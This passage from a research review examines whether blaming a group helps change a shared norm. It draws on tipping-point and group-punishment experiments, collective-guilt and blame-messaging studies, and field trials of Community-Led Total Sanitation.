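| **Small gain from green** | 43% | 0 |
| **Larger gain from green** | 30% | 6 |
| **Smaller penalty** | 23% | 5 |
| **Players set the penalty** | 40% on average | 1 |
| **Poll of players' preferences** | 43% | 5 |
| **News of what other groups preferred** | 43% | 4 |
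| **Groups of ten** | 43% | 3 |
| **Reward for changing early** | 43% | 3 |
| **Faster news of what others chose** | 43% | 1 |

A threshold model like Granovetter's correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. According to the model, groups almost always change if the tipping point is below about 35% and almost never do if it is higher.

In the version in which players set the penalty, they could have made it easier to switch colours by setting it low. Instead they raised it as the game went on, and five of the six groups stayed with blue, which suggests that groups may not change a norm on their own. Players who had just lost a lot of money through a mismatch were particularly likely to raise the penalty. Colleagues may react similarly to the first person who stops replying, because she causes them trouble before she does them any good. The penalty fell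 on anybody who didn't match, so a higher one protected whichever colour was more common. People who blame others for not fitting in will usually protect the old norm, unless they blame only those who keep it going.

The poll worked much better. In period 14, when most players could be expected to prefer green, they voted on which colour they would like. The vote didn't change what anyone earned, and everyone already knew roughly how preferences were shifting, so its main effect was probably to convince each player that the others were about to move. It did this without accusing anyone. A show of hands at the Monday meeting might likewise convince each of the forty that the others are ready to change, and anyone who prefers to reproach them needs some reason to think that reproach would work better. With only six groups in each version, the difference between the poll's five successes and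 the four that followed news from other groups is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between five and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

Only one group changed when players got faster news about what others were choosing, and the faster news led fewer players to try green. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that it discouraged potential leaders by quickly showing them that nobody was following. The reward, which went to the four players who had chosen the winning colour for longest, produced leaders in every group, but half the groups still didn't change. It didn't encourage the players who were nearly ready to join, who are also needed for a change to spread through a group.

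Players who went first tended to be more willing to take risks and less keen to conform. Even in groups that changed, most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. Asking for volunteers, in an office or in the game, therefore means asking some people to accept a loss so that others can gain.

### Is a quarter enough?

The two experiments agree more about how groups tip than about what share of people it takes. The model that Andreoni and colleagues used also correctly predicts which of Centola's ten groups changed. But the tipping point in their own game could be 23% or 43%, depending on what players stood to gain and lose.

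*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a simulation paper, gives 20% to 30% as the typical share of committed people needed to change a convention, and says the share depends on how clustered people's contacts are and how much they remember. The range comes from experiments and simulations by Centola and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their result. Simulations also can't show whether new players would behave as the original 194 did, so repeating the experiment with other people would tell us more.

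In the invented office example, changing the norm in a department of forty takes 32 people if nobody blames those who still answer, and 16 if the blame is as strong as the penalty for stopping. Ten volunteers, the number suggested by the 25% figure, would be too few in either case. Sixteen people are 40% of the department, and at that level most of Andreoni's groups kept the old norm unless something else persuaded them that everyone was ready to change.

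### Fining three people for what one of them did

Experiments on group punishment mostly use the public goods game, a social dilemma played for money. Each player decides how much of her money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, whatever each put in.

Chapkovski had 108 students at Columbia University play in groups of three for 15 rounds, always with the same anonymous partners. Each player received 20 tokens a round, worth a dollar. A token in the pot paid half a token to each member, so the player who put it in lost half a token while the group gained half. In about one round in three, the computer checked the contributions. In some groups, anyone who had put in 10 tokens or fewer then lost 7. In the others, all three members lost 7 if any of them had put in 10 or fewer. In about half the groups, players could also punish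 each other directly, by paying one token to take two from another player.

When members couldn't punish each other, they contributed an average of 8.2 tokens under individual fines and 8.1 under group fines. When they could, they contributed 11.4 under individual fines and 10.0 under group fines. Group fines therefore did no good, and they may have done harm when members could punish each other, which is when Levinson's argument gives the most reason to expect a benefit. The harm is uncertain because Chapkovski's test counted each player's 15 choices as independent evidence, and there were only eight to ten groups under each set of rules. In a regression that allows for the repeated choices, group fines lowered contributions by 0.7 tokens overall, which could easily be chance.

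Chapkovski had predicted that members would punish each other more often and more heavily under group fines. He reports contributions but not how often members punished each other under each rule, so it's unclear whether group fines increased punishment to no effect or didn't increase it at all. Members already had good reason to police each other, because if one put in nothing instead of 11 tokens, each of the others lost 5.5 tokens from the pot. The risk of a group fine added only about 2.3 tokens to that loss.

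Chapkovski's game could not test the argument that group members know better than an outsider does who broke a rule, because the computer identified exactly who had contributed too little and fined the others anyway. More than half of the players called group fines unfair, and the fairer they thought a rule was, the more they contributed.

One result does favour group fines. Players whom the computer caught under group fines tended to comply afterwards, at least for a while, perhaps because they were embarrassed at having cost their partners money. Those it caught under individual fines contributed less in the next round. Men and women also responded very differently. Where members could punish each other, men contributed 14.7 tokens under group fines and 10.0 under individual ones, while women contributed 8.1 and 12.0. Chapkovski hadn't set out to study this difference, and the numbers of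 people are small, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### Penalties that members choose for themselves

A different version of group punishment worked well in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), in which 316 people played in groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round a player either kept 20 tokens or put them all into a pot that then paid 10 to every member. Players learned exactly how much the group had contributed, but the report they received about each individual was wrong four times in ten.

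In some groups, players could punish individuals, while in others they could punish the whole group, themselves included, at a total cost of 20 tokens each. Some groups decided on punishment after seeing the contributions, while others had to commit beforehand, and the punishment was then automatic. For group punishment, every member said what they wanted, and the computer carried out one member's choice, picked at random. The table shows the share of players who contributed in the last ten rounds.

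| | Decided afterwards | Committed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishing individuals** | 29% | 50% |
| **Punishing the whole group** | 30% | 66% |

Without punishment, the share was 34%. So, as in Chapkovski's game, punishing the whole group after the event did not increase cooperation, but committing to group punishment in advance roughly doubled it. Much of that increase came from the commitment, which also raised cooperation when the punishment fell on individuals. There is only weak evidence that group punishment worked better than individual punishment among people who had committed themselves.

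A player who keeps her tokens gains 10. If the group has agreed that everyone will lose 20 unless all four contribute, she does better by contributing when the other three do, but by keeping her tokens when any of them doesn't. The agreement therefore turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem. Once the penalty was in place, most groups learned to contribute, and 94% of their members did so in the final round.

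Groups that want such a penalty might already be more cooperative. The computer's random choice of member controls for this. When two of the four members had asked for the penalty, 76% of the group contributed if the computer picked one of them and 43% if it picked one of the others. When only one member had asked for it, the penalty made no clear difference to contributions, and the group earned slightly less with it, though that could be chance.

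Each member of these groups was avoiding a loss that she would suffer herself, under a rule that someone in the group had chosen. Members had no way to punish one person, so nobody was policing anyone else. The arrangement resembles the forty agreeing on Monday that the whole department will give up its Friday lunch if anybody sends a late message. They would need a more forgiving rule than the one in the game, because in a group of forty somebody will send a late message nearly every week.

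In *Blind justice*, Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010) found that a penalty members hadn't chosen did increase cooperation significantly, though never to the maximum. If the group reached, say, 70% of its best possible result, each member had a 30% chance of receiving nothing from the pot, however much they had personally contributed. Chapkovski objects that the design guaranteed the increase, because the risk grew with every extra person who held back, which made it rational to cooperate. That objection seems a little unfair, because anyone designing a real penalty would want it to make cooperation rational.

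### Being one of a group that did wrong

El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2020), in *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, tested 150 people in London to see whether people treat a group more gently than a person who does the same thing. In one game, someone split 10 points with a receiver, who could reject an unfair offer and leave everyone with nothing. In another, an observer with 5 points could spend one of them to take away 30% of what an unfair player had kept. Half the offers came from one person and half from a group of three, whose individual offers the computer averaged. The other players were simulated, but the participants thought they were real.

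People punished groups as readily as individuals. They took longer to decide about groups, but only when they were receiving the offer themselves. Receivers saw only the group's average offer, so they sometimes punished three people without knowing which of them had been stingy. El Zein and colleagues had expected that sharing responsibility would protect the group. One reason it didn't might be that punishing a group was more attractive, because the punisher could take points from three people while giving up no more than it took to punish one.

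Participants also made slightly lower offers when they were part of a group. The difference came almost entirely from people who offered little anyway, so perhaps being in a group gave them an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

El Zein and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier public goods game with 40 participants, in which four players could punish each other after each round. The more players in a group who had contributed less than half of what they could, the less likely anyone was to punish. This is a problem for anyone who relies on members to reproach each other over a widespread practice. When a norm requires mass opt-in, nearly everybody starts out breaking it, and that seems to be when people are least inclined to object.

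### Policing, resisting or giving up

When an outsider imposed the group penalty in Chapkovski's game, members who could control each other cooperated no more than under individual fines, and perhaps somewhat less. This counts against Levinson's hope that members would police one another. Duell's game succeeded because members chose the rule, without any policing.

The opposite worry, that members will unite against the punisher, has hardly been tested fairly. Chapkovski's players were anonymous and had no way to organise, and their punisher was a computer program that they couldn't deceive or embarrass. The closest test is an unpublished 2007 experiment by Eric Dickson, which Chapkovski describes. One member of each group of five could punish the others collectively. Group punishment produced a small, short-lived rise in cooperation when the punisher profited from the group's success, but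 cooperation fell when the punisher's interests ran against the group's. This suggests that a director who reprimands the whole department for late messages will do better if everyone can see that she doesn't gain from the lateness herself.

Even members who want to police each other may gain little by it. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, studied games in which players can retaliate against those who punish them. They note that groups often end up no better off under these rules, and in their own experiment the benefits of punishment were modest whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions. Most laboratory games forbid such retaliation, but it is always possible in an office.

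### Strangers, tokens and an hour or so

Almost all of these players were strangers, and it is hard to say whether friends would respond better or worse to group punishment. A player who doesn't mind losing tokens might care a great deal about a friend losing a bonus, but friends are also much better at covering for one another.

The games were also short. In Duell's experiment, groups that could commit to a penalty earned less than unpunished groups in the first half of the game and did better only towards the end, so Chapkovski's 15 rounds may have been too few for group fines to start working. On the other hand, a norm that people have followed for 20 years should be harder to shift than one they learned ten minutes ago, and in Centola's model longer memories do raise the tipping point.

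The group punishment experiments used groups of three to five. Heckathorn's theory gives reasons to expect the method to work less well as groups grow, so poor results in such small groups are stronger evidence against it. Tipping may be less affected by group size. In Centola's simulations, the tipping point stayed at about 24% for populations of 1,000 to 100,000, and it was only slightly lower when each person dealt with just a few others. But the simulated people met at random. In a real profession, those most attached to a practice may deal mostly with each other and seldom meet anyone who has given it up.

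The most important difference for a question about blame is that nobody in these games blamed anybody in words. Chapkovski deliberately kept words like "punishment" out of his instructions. In Andreoni and colleagues' account, players thought others ought to choose blue because everyone earned more from it, which is much weaker than believing that a colleague is letting you down. A player who lost 7 tokens because of a stranger may have been annoyed, but nobody told her that she was partly responsible for what the stranger did, so she had no accusation to feel guilty about or take offence at.

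## Experiments with messages that hold a group responsible

Psychologists have run experiments with the accusations that those games left out. Participants typically read a short text about harm that their country, or people who live as they do, have caused, then report how guilty they feel and what they would be willing to do about it. Researchers assign versions of the text at random, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the wording. But nearly all participants read alone and answer within minutes, so the results are better evidence of a person's first reaction to an accusation than of how a group responds to one.

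### Guilt for what other people did

Collective guilt is guilt a person feels for what their group did, whether or not they took part. Even small children seem to feel it. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes an experiment in which five-year-olds showed more signs of guilt, and were more willing to make amends, when a member of their own group had misbehaved than when a member of another group had.

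In the founding experiments on adults, Doosje, Branscombe and colleagues (*Guilty by association*, 1998) showed that people can feel guilty on behalf of a group, and that this differs from feeling guilty about their own conduct. They then gave Dutch participants one of three short histories of Dutch rule in Indonesia, which ended in the 1940s. The history was wholly negative, wholly positive or mixed. Participants had already rated how strongly they identified with being Dutch.

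People felt guiltiest after the negative history and least guilty after the positive one, however strongly they identified with the country. But after the mixed history, strong identifiers felt less guilty than weak identifiers and were less in favour of compensating Indonesia. Doosje, Branscombe and colleagues (2006) explain in *Antecedents and Consequences of Group-Based Guilt* that a wholly negative account leaves little room for interpretation, while a mixed one lets people who care about their group avoid guilt.

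Most everyday practices have both good and bad effects. Staff who answer messages at night wear each other out, but they also rescue late orders and help colleagues in trouble. The people proudest of the department would probably be quick to mention these benefits.

The 2006 paper includes an experiment on whether it matters who makes the accusation. The participants were 233 students at a Dutch university, with an average age of 21, too young to have taken part in the events. They all read the same wholly negative page about the colonial period, but some were told that Dutch historians had written it and the rest that American historians had. They then rated statements such as "I feel guilty about the negative things the Dutch have done to Indonesians" from 1 to 7.

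Students who identified strongly with the Netherlands felt guiltier than the others when the historians were supposedly Dutch, but not when they were supposedly American. Students also trusted the Americans less, rating their credibility 4.0 out of 7 against 4.7 for the Dutch, and the strong identifiers trusted them least. So the people who care most about a group may take criticism to heart only when it comes from inside. Even so, students who identified more strongly were slightly less in favour of giving Indonesia more money, whoever had supposedly written the page.

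Some outsiders may have more influence than others. In *The threat of those who "understand"*, Zebel, Doosje and Spears predicted that disapproval from the victims would increase guilt, because victims know what happened and have a right to complain, and that disapproval from a group with a bad record of its own would reduce it. By that reasoning, the forty should take a complaint from their own families more seriously than one from a rival firm that works just as late.

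People can also feel collective guilt about something their group is still doing. In *Collective Guilt Mediates the Effect of Beliefs about Global Warming*, Ferguson and Branscombe (2010) varied what participants believed about the causes and effects of global warming. Participants felt guiltiest about Americans' emissions when they believed that humans were causing the warming and that its effects would be minor. This guilt, rather than anxiety, explained why some beliefs made people more willing to save energy and pay green taxes. Minor effects may have produced more guilt than severe ones because people let themselves feel guilty only about harm they think they can still repair. If so, campaigners who describe a practice as a catastrophe may make it easier for people not to feel guilty about it.

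### Everyone's emissions or your own

Obradovich and Guenther (2016), in *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors*, asked whether it is better to stress personal or collective responsibility for climate change. Participants spent three or four minutes writing a short paragraph. Some answered the question "In what ways do you cause climate change?" Others wrote about how emissions "are collectively produced", with cars, planes and heating as examples. A control group wrote about their daily routine.

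For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,215 participants through the National Audubon Society, an American conservation organisation. One in every 100 would win $100, and each person decided beforehand how much of the prize to give to the society's climate work. Those who had written about collective causes pledged $5.55 (7%) more than the control group. Those who had written about their own emissions pledged about the same as the control group. At least half of all participants pledged the whole $100, so there was little room for an increase.

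The second experiment used 304 members of the public who did paid online tasks. Those who had written about collective causes pledged $7 more, or about 50% more, than those who had written about their own emissions. They also pledged $6.60 more than the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When 238 of the 304 answered again, typically two days later, the gap between the collective and personal groups was still $6.80. In a third experiment, with 451 people, the collective group rated themselves more likely to cut their own emissions than the personal group did, with the control group in between.

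Researchers usually compare such results by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.2 is small, and means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of people in the lower one. Obradovich and Guenther's main effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.30.

These experiments may not support telling a group that it is responsible, because the collective question held nobody responsible. It described where emissions come from without mentioning Americans, drivers or the reader, whereas the personal question directly accused the reader. The results may therefore show that people give more when nobody accuses them.

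Guilt doesn't seem to explain the difference, because guilt scores in the third experiment were about the same in all three groups. The collective group reported more negative feelings, though, such as fear and anxiety. Obradovich and Guenther suggest two explanations. People who had to think about their own emissions may have been uncomfortable and tried to avoid the subject. They were somewhat less likely to return for the follow-up survey, although that could be chance. Alternatively, thinking about their own emissions may have led them to consider what action would cost them, while the others thought about the wider problem.

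### Blaming people who eat meat

Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar (2021), in *The cost of attributing moral blame*, compared blaming people with excusing them. In three experiments in Israel, meat eaters read flyers that gave the same information about how animals suffer on factory farms but had different titles and opening sentences. The blaming flyer was titled "Eating meat is a violent act" and included the sentence "It is well known that by consuming meat you support this industry." The absolving flyer included the question "What does the meat industry have to hide?" and a statement that farms keep their barns out of public view. This wording excused readers only for eating meat before they knew how the animals were treated.

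In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 301 people through social media and asked them to rate how willing they were to take steps such as trying a meatless Monday. Readers of the blaming flyer averaged 3.8 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for readers of the absolving flyer, an effect size of 0.38. Readers of the blaming flyer also expressed less support for vegan and vegetarian diets.

The second experiment, with 689 paid members of a survey panel, found no significant differences. These readers didn't find the blaming flyer significantly more blaming, so they may not have read it closely. They were older and more conservative than the people in the first experiment, though the researchers found no sign that age, gender or politics changed the effect.

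The third experiment, with 316 people from social media and a college campus, added a neutral flyer called "Consumption of meat in Israel: the facts". The table gives the average answers.

| | Blaming flyer | Neutral flyer | Absolving flyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Willing to move towards a vegan or vegetarian diet (1–10)** | 3.87 | 4.45 | 4.67 |
| **Supports such diets (1–10)** | 4.56 | 5.03 | 5.22 |
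| **Believes they could change their own diet (1–7)** | 4.38 | 4.72 | 4.91 |
| **Resents the pressure (1–7)** | 3.04 | 2.88 | 2.54 |

Over the three experiments, blaming people rather than absolving them lowered both support and willingness by about 0.2. It is less clear that blame does worse than neutral information. In the third experiment, Shulman and colleagues tested only for differences in the predicted direction, which makes a difference easier to find. On the more usual two-sided test, the gap in willingness between the blaming and neutral flyers would not be statistically significant.

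Readers of the blaming flyer became defensive. They hadn't simply stopped reading, because they remembered the facts as well as everyone else. In both experiments that found an effect, they were less inclined than absolved readers to see veganism as a moral question. In the third experiment, they were also less confident that they could change their diet and more annoyed by the message. Fricker argued that the point of blame is remorse, but these readers moved slightly further from it.

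The absolving flyer is also a small test of Calhoun's worry that excusing everyone makes a bad practice seem permitted. The people it excused were the most willing to change, which suggests that a critic can excuse people's past conduct without making them complacent about the future. This doesn't refute Calhoun, because she was concerned with a whole society, while Shulman and colleagues measured what individuals said a few minutes after reading.

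The defensiveness was slight, but in the office model even a little anger among people who were nearly ready to stop could prevent a change from starting. Shulman and colleagues suggest that participants in the two experiments that found an effect were probably more open to vegetarian ideas than the survey panel. If that is why the blaming flyer put them off, blame may do the most harm among the people a campaign needs first.

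These flyers blamed readers for their own diets. Shulman and colleagues point out that they didn't test blame aimed at a group, such as society or all meat eaters. Blame might hurt less when many people share it, or it might be just as counterproductive because people's self-esteem depends partly on their groups.

### Responsible for a flood in Lagos

Blaming a group does at least make people feel more responsible. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, ran three experiments in the UK. In one, 252 people read about life in Lagos, Nigeria. Some read that climate change was harming the city and that UK residents had contributed to it. Others read that multinational oil companies had caused the same harm. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated UK citizens' responsibility at 60 on average, and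 the second group rated it at 49.

Psychologists had earlier reported a form of defensiveness in which people who learned that their group had harmed another seemed to regard the victims as less capable of emotions that we think of as uniquely human, such as hope or remorse. Brennan and colleagues found no evidence of this. Participants who had read about the harm thought that the residents of Lagos felt more negative emotions, whoever had caused the harm. The result was the same for workers who make cheap clothes in exploitative conditions. Brennan and colleagues add that the earlier evidence was weak, with small samples and some results that were not statistically significant.

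So people can accept that their group is responsible without belittling the victims. But the experiments didn't measure whether people who felt more responsible were more willing to help.

### Expecting to be ashamed

People may want to stop their group from doing something wrong to avoid being ashamed of it later. Shepherd, Spears and Manstead (2013), in *'This will bring shame on our nation'*, told 179 English students at Cardiff University about a plan to charge Welsh students an extra £1,250 to study in England. The more ashamed or angry the students expected to feel if this happened, the more they wanted to protest. Guilt did not predict wanting to protest once the researchers had allowed for shame and anger. It may make people want to compensate the victims but not to demonstrate. The researchers had similar results for shame and anger with another 186 people.

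These results are correlations, and some students may have expected to feel ashamed because they already opposed the plan. In a third experiment, Shepherd and colleagues tried to bring such feelings to mind. They told 128 students that Britain might bomb Iran's nuclear facilities and asked how willing they would be to protest. Some students rated how guilty, ashamed and angry they would feel about the bombing before they answered, while others rated these emotions afterwards.

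The prompt accused nobody, but it backfired among students for whom being British mattered most. Their willingness to protest was 2.1 if they rated the emotions first and 3.5 if they rated them afterwards. They also expected to feel less ashamed, probably because they had found ways to justify the bombing. Among students who cared less about being British, the prompt had no significant effect on willingness to protest. The experiment divided 128 people among four versions, so this result needs repeating. But it is a warning to anyone who hopes, as some campaigners against flying do, that the prospect of shame will change people's behaviour.

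### How well guilt works

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies of guilt appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by making them feel guilty. The studies had 7,512 participants in total. On average, an appeal had an effect of 0.19 compared with a neutral message. The table shows how much the effect depended on the kind of appeal.

| Kind of appeal | Number of studies | Average effect |
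|---|---|---|
| **All guilt appeals** | 26 | 0.19 |
| **Described the harm without saying that the audience was responsible** | 14 | 0.36 |
| **Said that the audience was responsible** | 12 | 0.08 |
| **Suggested a way to make amends** | 23 | 0.22 |
| **Suggested no way to make amends** | 3 | −0.20 |

Appeals that blamed the audience did hardly better than a neutral message, while those that only described the harm had more than four times the effect. The use of blame was not randomly assigned across studies, so the two sets may also differ in topic, audience or quality. When Peng and colleagues adjusted for other features of the appeals, the estimated difference was still 0.28, but the uncertainty range included zero.

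Peng and colleagues have two explanations. The first is that a persuader can remind people of their obligations to others and of what they could contribute, without saying that they caused the problem. The feeling of responsibility then comes from the audience rather than from the persuader. This resembles Young's idea of responsibility without blame. The second is that people may accept that they helped cause a harm but reject the blame, because they think their conduct was justified. The forty colleagues could use any of their three excuses in this way.

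Guilt can make people helpful. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* (Graton and Mailliez, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants who believed they had broken a researcher's camera were more likely than others to warn a stranger whose bag was open. Nobody had accused them or asked them for help. In later experiments, Graton and colleagues found that people who felt guilty were helpful when a message hinted at how to make amends, but tended to do the opposite of what it asked when the request was blatant. Psychologists call this reactance, which means resisting pressure in order to protect one's freedom.

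The combined advice is to give people something useful to do and let them decide whether to do it. Three studies are too few to show that appeals are harmful when they suggest no action. But reproaching people without giving them a way to put things right seems a poor method, even if they deserve the reproach.

Graton and Mailliez also report that in one set of experiments, guilt led people to make amends only if the victim was there to see it. That would help a reformer in an office, where the people whose evenings suffer sit in the same room. It would make guilt less promising for getting people to act for strangers or future generations.

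### Giving people a task

Germany allows a better test of whether guilt or a task matters more, because people there grow up knowing about a terrible wrong that their country committed before most of them were born. Ditlmann, Firestone and Turkoglu (2025), in *Participating in a Digital-History Project Mobilizes People for Symbolic Justice*, studied #everynamecounts, a project in which volunteers type up scanned records of people the Nazis persecuted. The volunteers' work helps descendants find out what happened to their relatives.

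In the first experiment, 552 students at two German universities came to a laboratory. Some spent 15 to 20 minutes typing up registration cards of prisoners at the Buchenwald concentration camp, usually finishing about three. The rest read about the archive and its cards. Those who had typed up cards were more willing to do things such as commemorate the victims (an effect of 0.24) and more convinced that their own contribution counted (0.31). But they did not feel clearly more collective guilt, as the effect of 0.07 could easily be chance.

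The second experiment compared online workers who took part in the project with others who did nothing beforehand. None of the 900 workers had been alive under the Nazis, as the oldest was 76 in 2023. Taking part increased their willingness to commemorate the victims by about 0.5 and their collective guilt by 0.17. It also strengthened their belief that their own contribution counted (by 0.46) and that German society could succeed together (by 0.34).

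Ditlmann and colleagues conclude that people probably became more willing to act because they felt more able to make a difference. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't vary that feeling separately from the task. Typing out one prisoner's name, age and profession might also affect people in ways that questions about guilt or ability wouldn't reveal.

Larger experiments on climate messages point in a similar direction. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents to see which increased public, political and financial support for climate action. The approach that worked most consistently raised support by up to 10 percentage points. According to the Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), it told people that "collective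 action has worked in the past, it can work again" and that taking part can feel good. Because the message combined these two ideas, the result can't show how much each contributed.

Messages that tell people they can make a difference don't always work best. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Some approaches tried to persuade people that their actions have an effect, but stressing the social relevance of the subject did the most to get them to share news articles. Sharing an article is easy, though, so people may do it without believing that the group will succeed. That belief should matter more when people would lose out by acting alone.

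A reformer at the Monday meeting could use these findings without accusing anyone. She might say that another department stopped sending messages at night last year and ask who would help draft a rule. If she instead said that everyone in the room had been inconsiderate for years, her colleagues might agree but still have no reason to think that all forty could stop together.

Nobody has quite tested the message "our group did this" against "our group can put this right" with the same audience and the same practice. Brennan and colleagues used messages that blamed a particular group but didn't ask what people would do. Shulman and colleagues measured what people would do, but their messages blamed individuals. Ditlmann and colleagues gave people a task but didn't compare it with an accusation.

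### From saying to doing

Most of these results concern what people said they would do. In Peng and colleagues' analysis, guilt appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on people's intentions and 0.16 on their behaviour. The effects also seemed to fade, averaging 0.21 immediately after the appeal and 0.13 within a week. The one study that measured them later found −0.03. Few studies measured effects after a delay, so the last two figures are tentative.

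The German project had a similar pattern. Ditlmann and colleagues let the students divide €100 of real money among four organisations, and those who had typed up records gave about €4 more to a concentration-camp memorial than those who had only read about the archive. Two to three weeks after the second experiment, the online workers who had taken part were still more willing to commemorate the victims. But they gave only €2.70 more, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no more likely to write to Germany's president about vandalism at Holocaust memorials or to click on a link about another remembrance project. Only 487 of the 900 workers returned for this follow-up, so it may have missed a small effect.

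The donations in Obradovich and Guenther's experiments were also real, but they cost people little. Each person had a 1% chance of winning $100, so a promise to give it all away cost $1 on average. Few people would be as willing to make a larger sacrifice, such as giving up a holiday.

These actions also differ from changes that need many people at once, because a person can donate, protest or skip meat on Mondays without first checking that everybody else will. Some of these actions achieve more when others join in, but none makes the first person to act look lazy to her colleagues. A message might therefore persuade someone to donate but not to switch off her phone.

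Almost none of the researchers asked whether a norm had changed. Ditlmann and colleagues came closest by measuring what participants believed about other Germans, such as whether many "actively contribute to the memory of the Nazi past". Typing up records didn't change these beliefs compared with reading about the archive. Compared with doing nothing, taking part raised them by 0.17, perhaps because participants learned how many others had helped. But the researchers didn't measure whether other Germans were doing more than before, and a few hundred participants scattered around the country couldn't be expected to have that effect.

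Scattered readers also can't see one another react, as people at a meeting can. To test messages at meetings, researchers would have to assign whole groups to messages at random. They could hold meetings in 120 offices where staff answer messages at night. In a quarter of the offices, the speaker would blame the staff for the practice. In another quarter, she would say that ending it was now their job, and in a third, she would only report how many of them disliked it. In the rest, she would talk about something else. Three months later, the researchers would count the messages sent after 7 p.m. and ask the staff what they thought their colleagues expected of them.

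## Field programmes that ask a whole community to change

Researchers have already run similar experiments in villages. Governments and charities asked everyone in a village to give up a practice together. The researchers chose at random which villages took part, then went back months or years later to see what had changed.

Most of these trials concern open defecation, which means relieving oneself in fields, bushes or rivers instead of in a latrine. Rain, flies and animals carry the faeces into food and water, so a family that builds a latrine is still at risk if its neighbours don't use one. The family pays the whole cost of its latrine but gets only part of the benefit, which makes this mainly a social dilemma. Other programmes try to end female genital cutting, the removal of part or all of a girl's external genitals for no medical reason. Parents who refuse may fear that nobody will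 marry their daughter, so this looks more like a coordination problem.

### A session of Community-Led Total Sanitation

Kamal Kar, a development consultant, devised Community-Led Total Sanitation in Bangladesh in 1999 and 2000. Older programmes gave people latrines, which often went unused. Kar's approach gives them nothing and tries to make the whole village want to stop defecating in the open. *Handbook on Community-Led Total Sanitation* (Kar and Chambers, 2008) describes the central meeting, which usually lasts three to five hours.

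A few facilitators arrive and say they are studying sanitation in the district. They ask for the crudest local word for faeces and use it from then on. They ask anyone who has defecated in the open that day to raise a hand. Then they walk with the villagers to the places people use and stay there asking questions while everyone breathes in the smell, even if the villagers try to move them on. Kar and Chambers think people no longer notice these places until they have to stand in them with a visitor.

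Back in the village, people draw a large map on the ground. Each household puts down a card for its home, draws a line to the place where its members defecate, and scatters yellow powder there. The facilitators then ask where people go at night, in the rain or when they are ill, and the yellow patches spread towards the houses. Each family works out how much excrement it adds to the total, and everyone applauds the family that produces the most. Villagers also add up what the village spends on treating diarrhoea.

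Next, a facilitator asks for a glass of drinking water and checks that people would drink it. He pulls out one of his hairs, touches it to some faeces, dips it in the glass and offers the water again, but nobody will take it. He asks how many legs a fly has, and whether its six legs would pick up more faeces than one hair. Eventually somebody says that they are all eating each other's faeces. Facilitators must not say this first, because the villagers have to reach the conclusion themselves.

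The facilitator still doesn't ask anyone to stop. He says they are free to carry on, and may offer to record the village as one that has chosen to. If people are undecided, he asks to photograph those who will continue. They usually object, and while they argue, he invites anyone who wants to stop to come forward for applause. The others often follow. Before the team leaves, the villagers form a committee, list who will build a latrine and by when, and copy the map onto paper so they can mark each household's progress in public. The goal is a village with no open defecation, preferably within three months. Officials then inspect it, and there is a celebration.

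Like the poll in Andreoni's game, the show of hands tells each person that others are ready to change. But the session also makes people ashamed of what they have been doing, without anyone accusing them. The criticism comes from insiders, as it does in the colonial history credited to Dutch historians. Since everyone is both culprit and victim, nobody has to defend themselves against anyone else.

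The facilitator's neutrality is partly a pretence, though. Kar and Chambers suggest that he apologise several times, with folded hands, for any impression that he wants people to build latrines. He tells them to carry on as they are because he expects this to shame them into stopping, and admitting that would spoil the effect. In his defence, the facts he helps people discover are true, and if a village isn't interested he is supposed to thank everyone and leave.

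After the meeting, the pressure moves from the group to individuals. In parts of north-west Bangladesh, children known as the "army of scorpions" went out with whistles to catch people defecating in the open, and one youth said he had blown his at least 60 times. In a few cases, children marked the faeces with flags naming the person responsible. In the Indian district of Panipat, people assaulted a boy of about 12 three times for blowing his whistle at them, and after the third assault a special village meeting decided to end the practice.

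### What happened in four countries

*The dirty business of eliminating open defecation* (Cameron, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) compares trials of government programmes based on this method. The table shows the share of households with access to a toilet, among those that had none of their own at the start. It also shows a score for how often all households defecated in the open, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

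| | Visits by facilitators | Money for toilets | Access, without and with the programme | Open defecation, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mali** | 13 | No | 15% and 54% | 57 and 24 |
| **India** | 1 | Yes | 14% and 38% | 86 and 77 |
| **Tanzania** | 2 | No | 70% and 84% | 23 and 11 |
| **Indonesia** | 2 | No | 16% and 24% | 41 and 39 |

The drop in open defecation in Indonesia could easily be due to chance. In India, where the government subsidised toilets, access to them rose much more than open defecation fell, so some people probably had a toilet and didn't use it.

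Mali is the poorest of the four countries, and the programme there offered no money but had the largest effects, even on families who already owned a toilet. Those families' open defecation score fell from about 37 to 15, while toilet owners in the other countries showed no clear change. The Malian families had nothing to build, so the programme must have changed their behaviour. Facilitators in Mali came back every month for a year, and nobody knows how much of the change a single visit would have produced.

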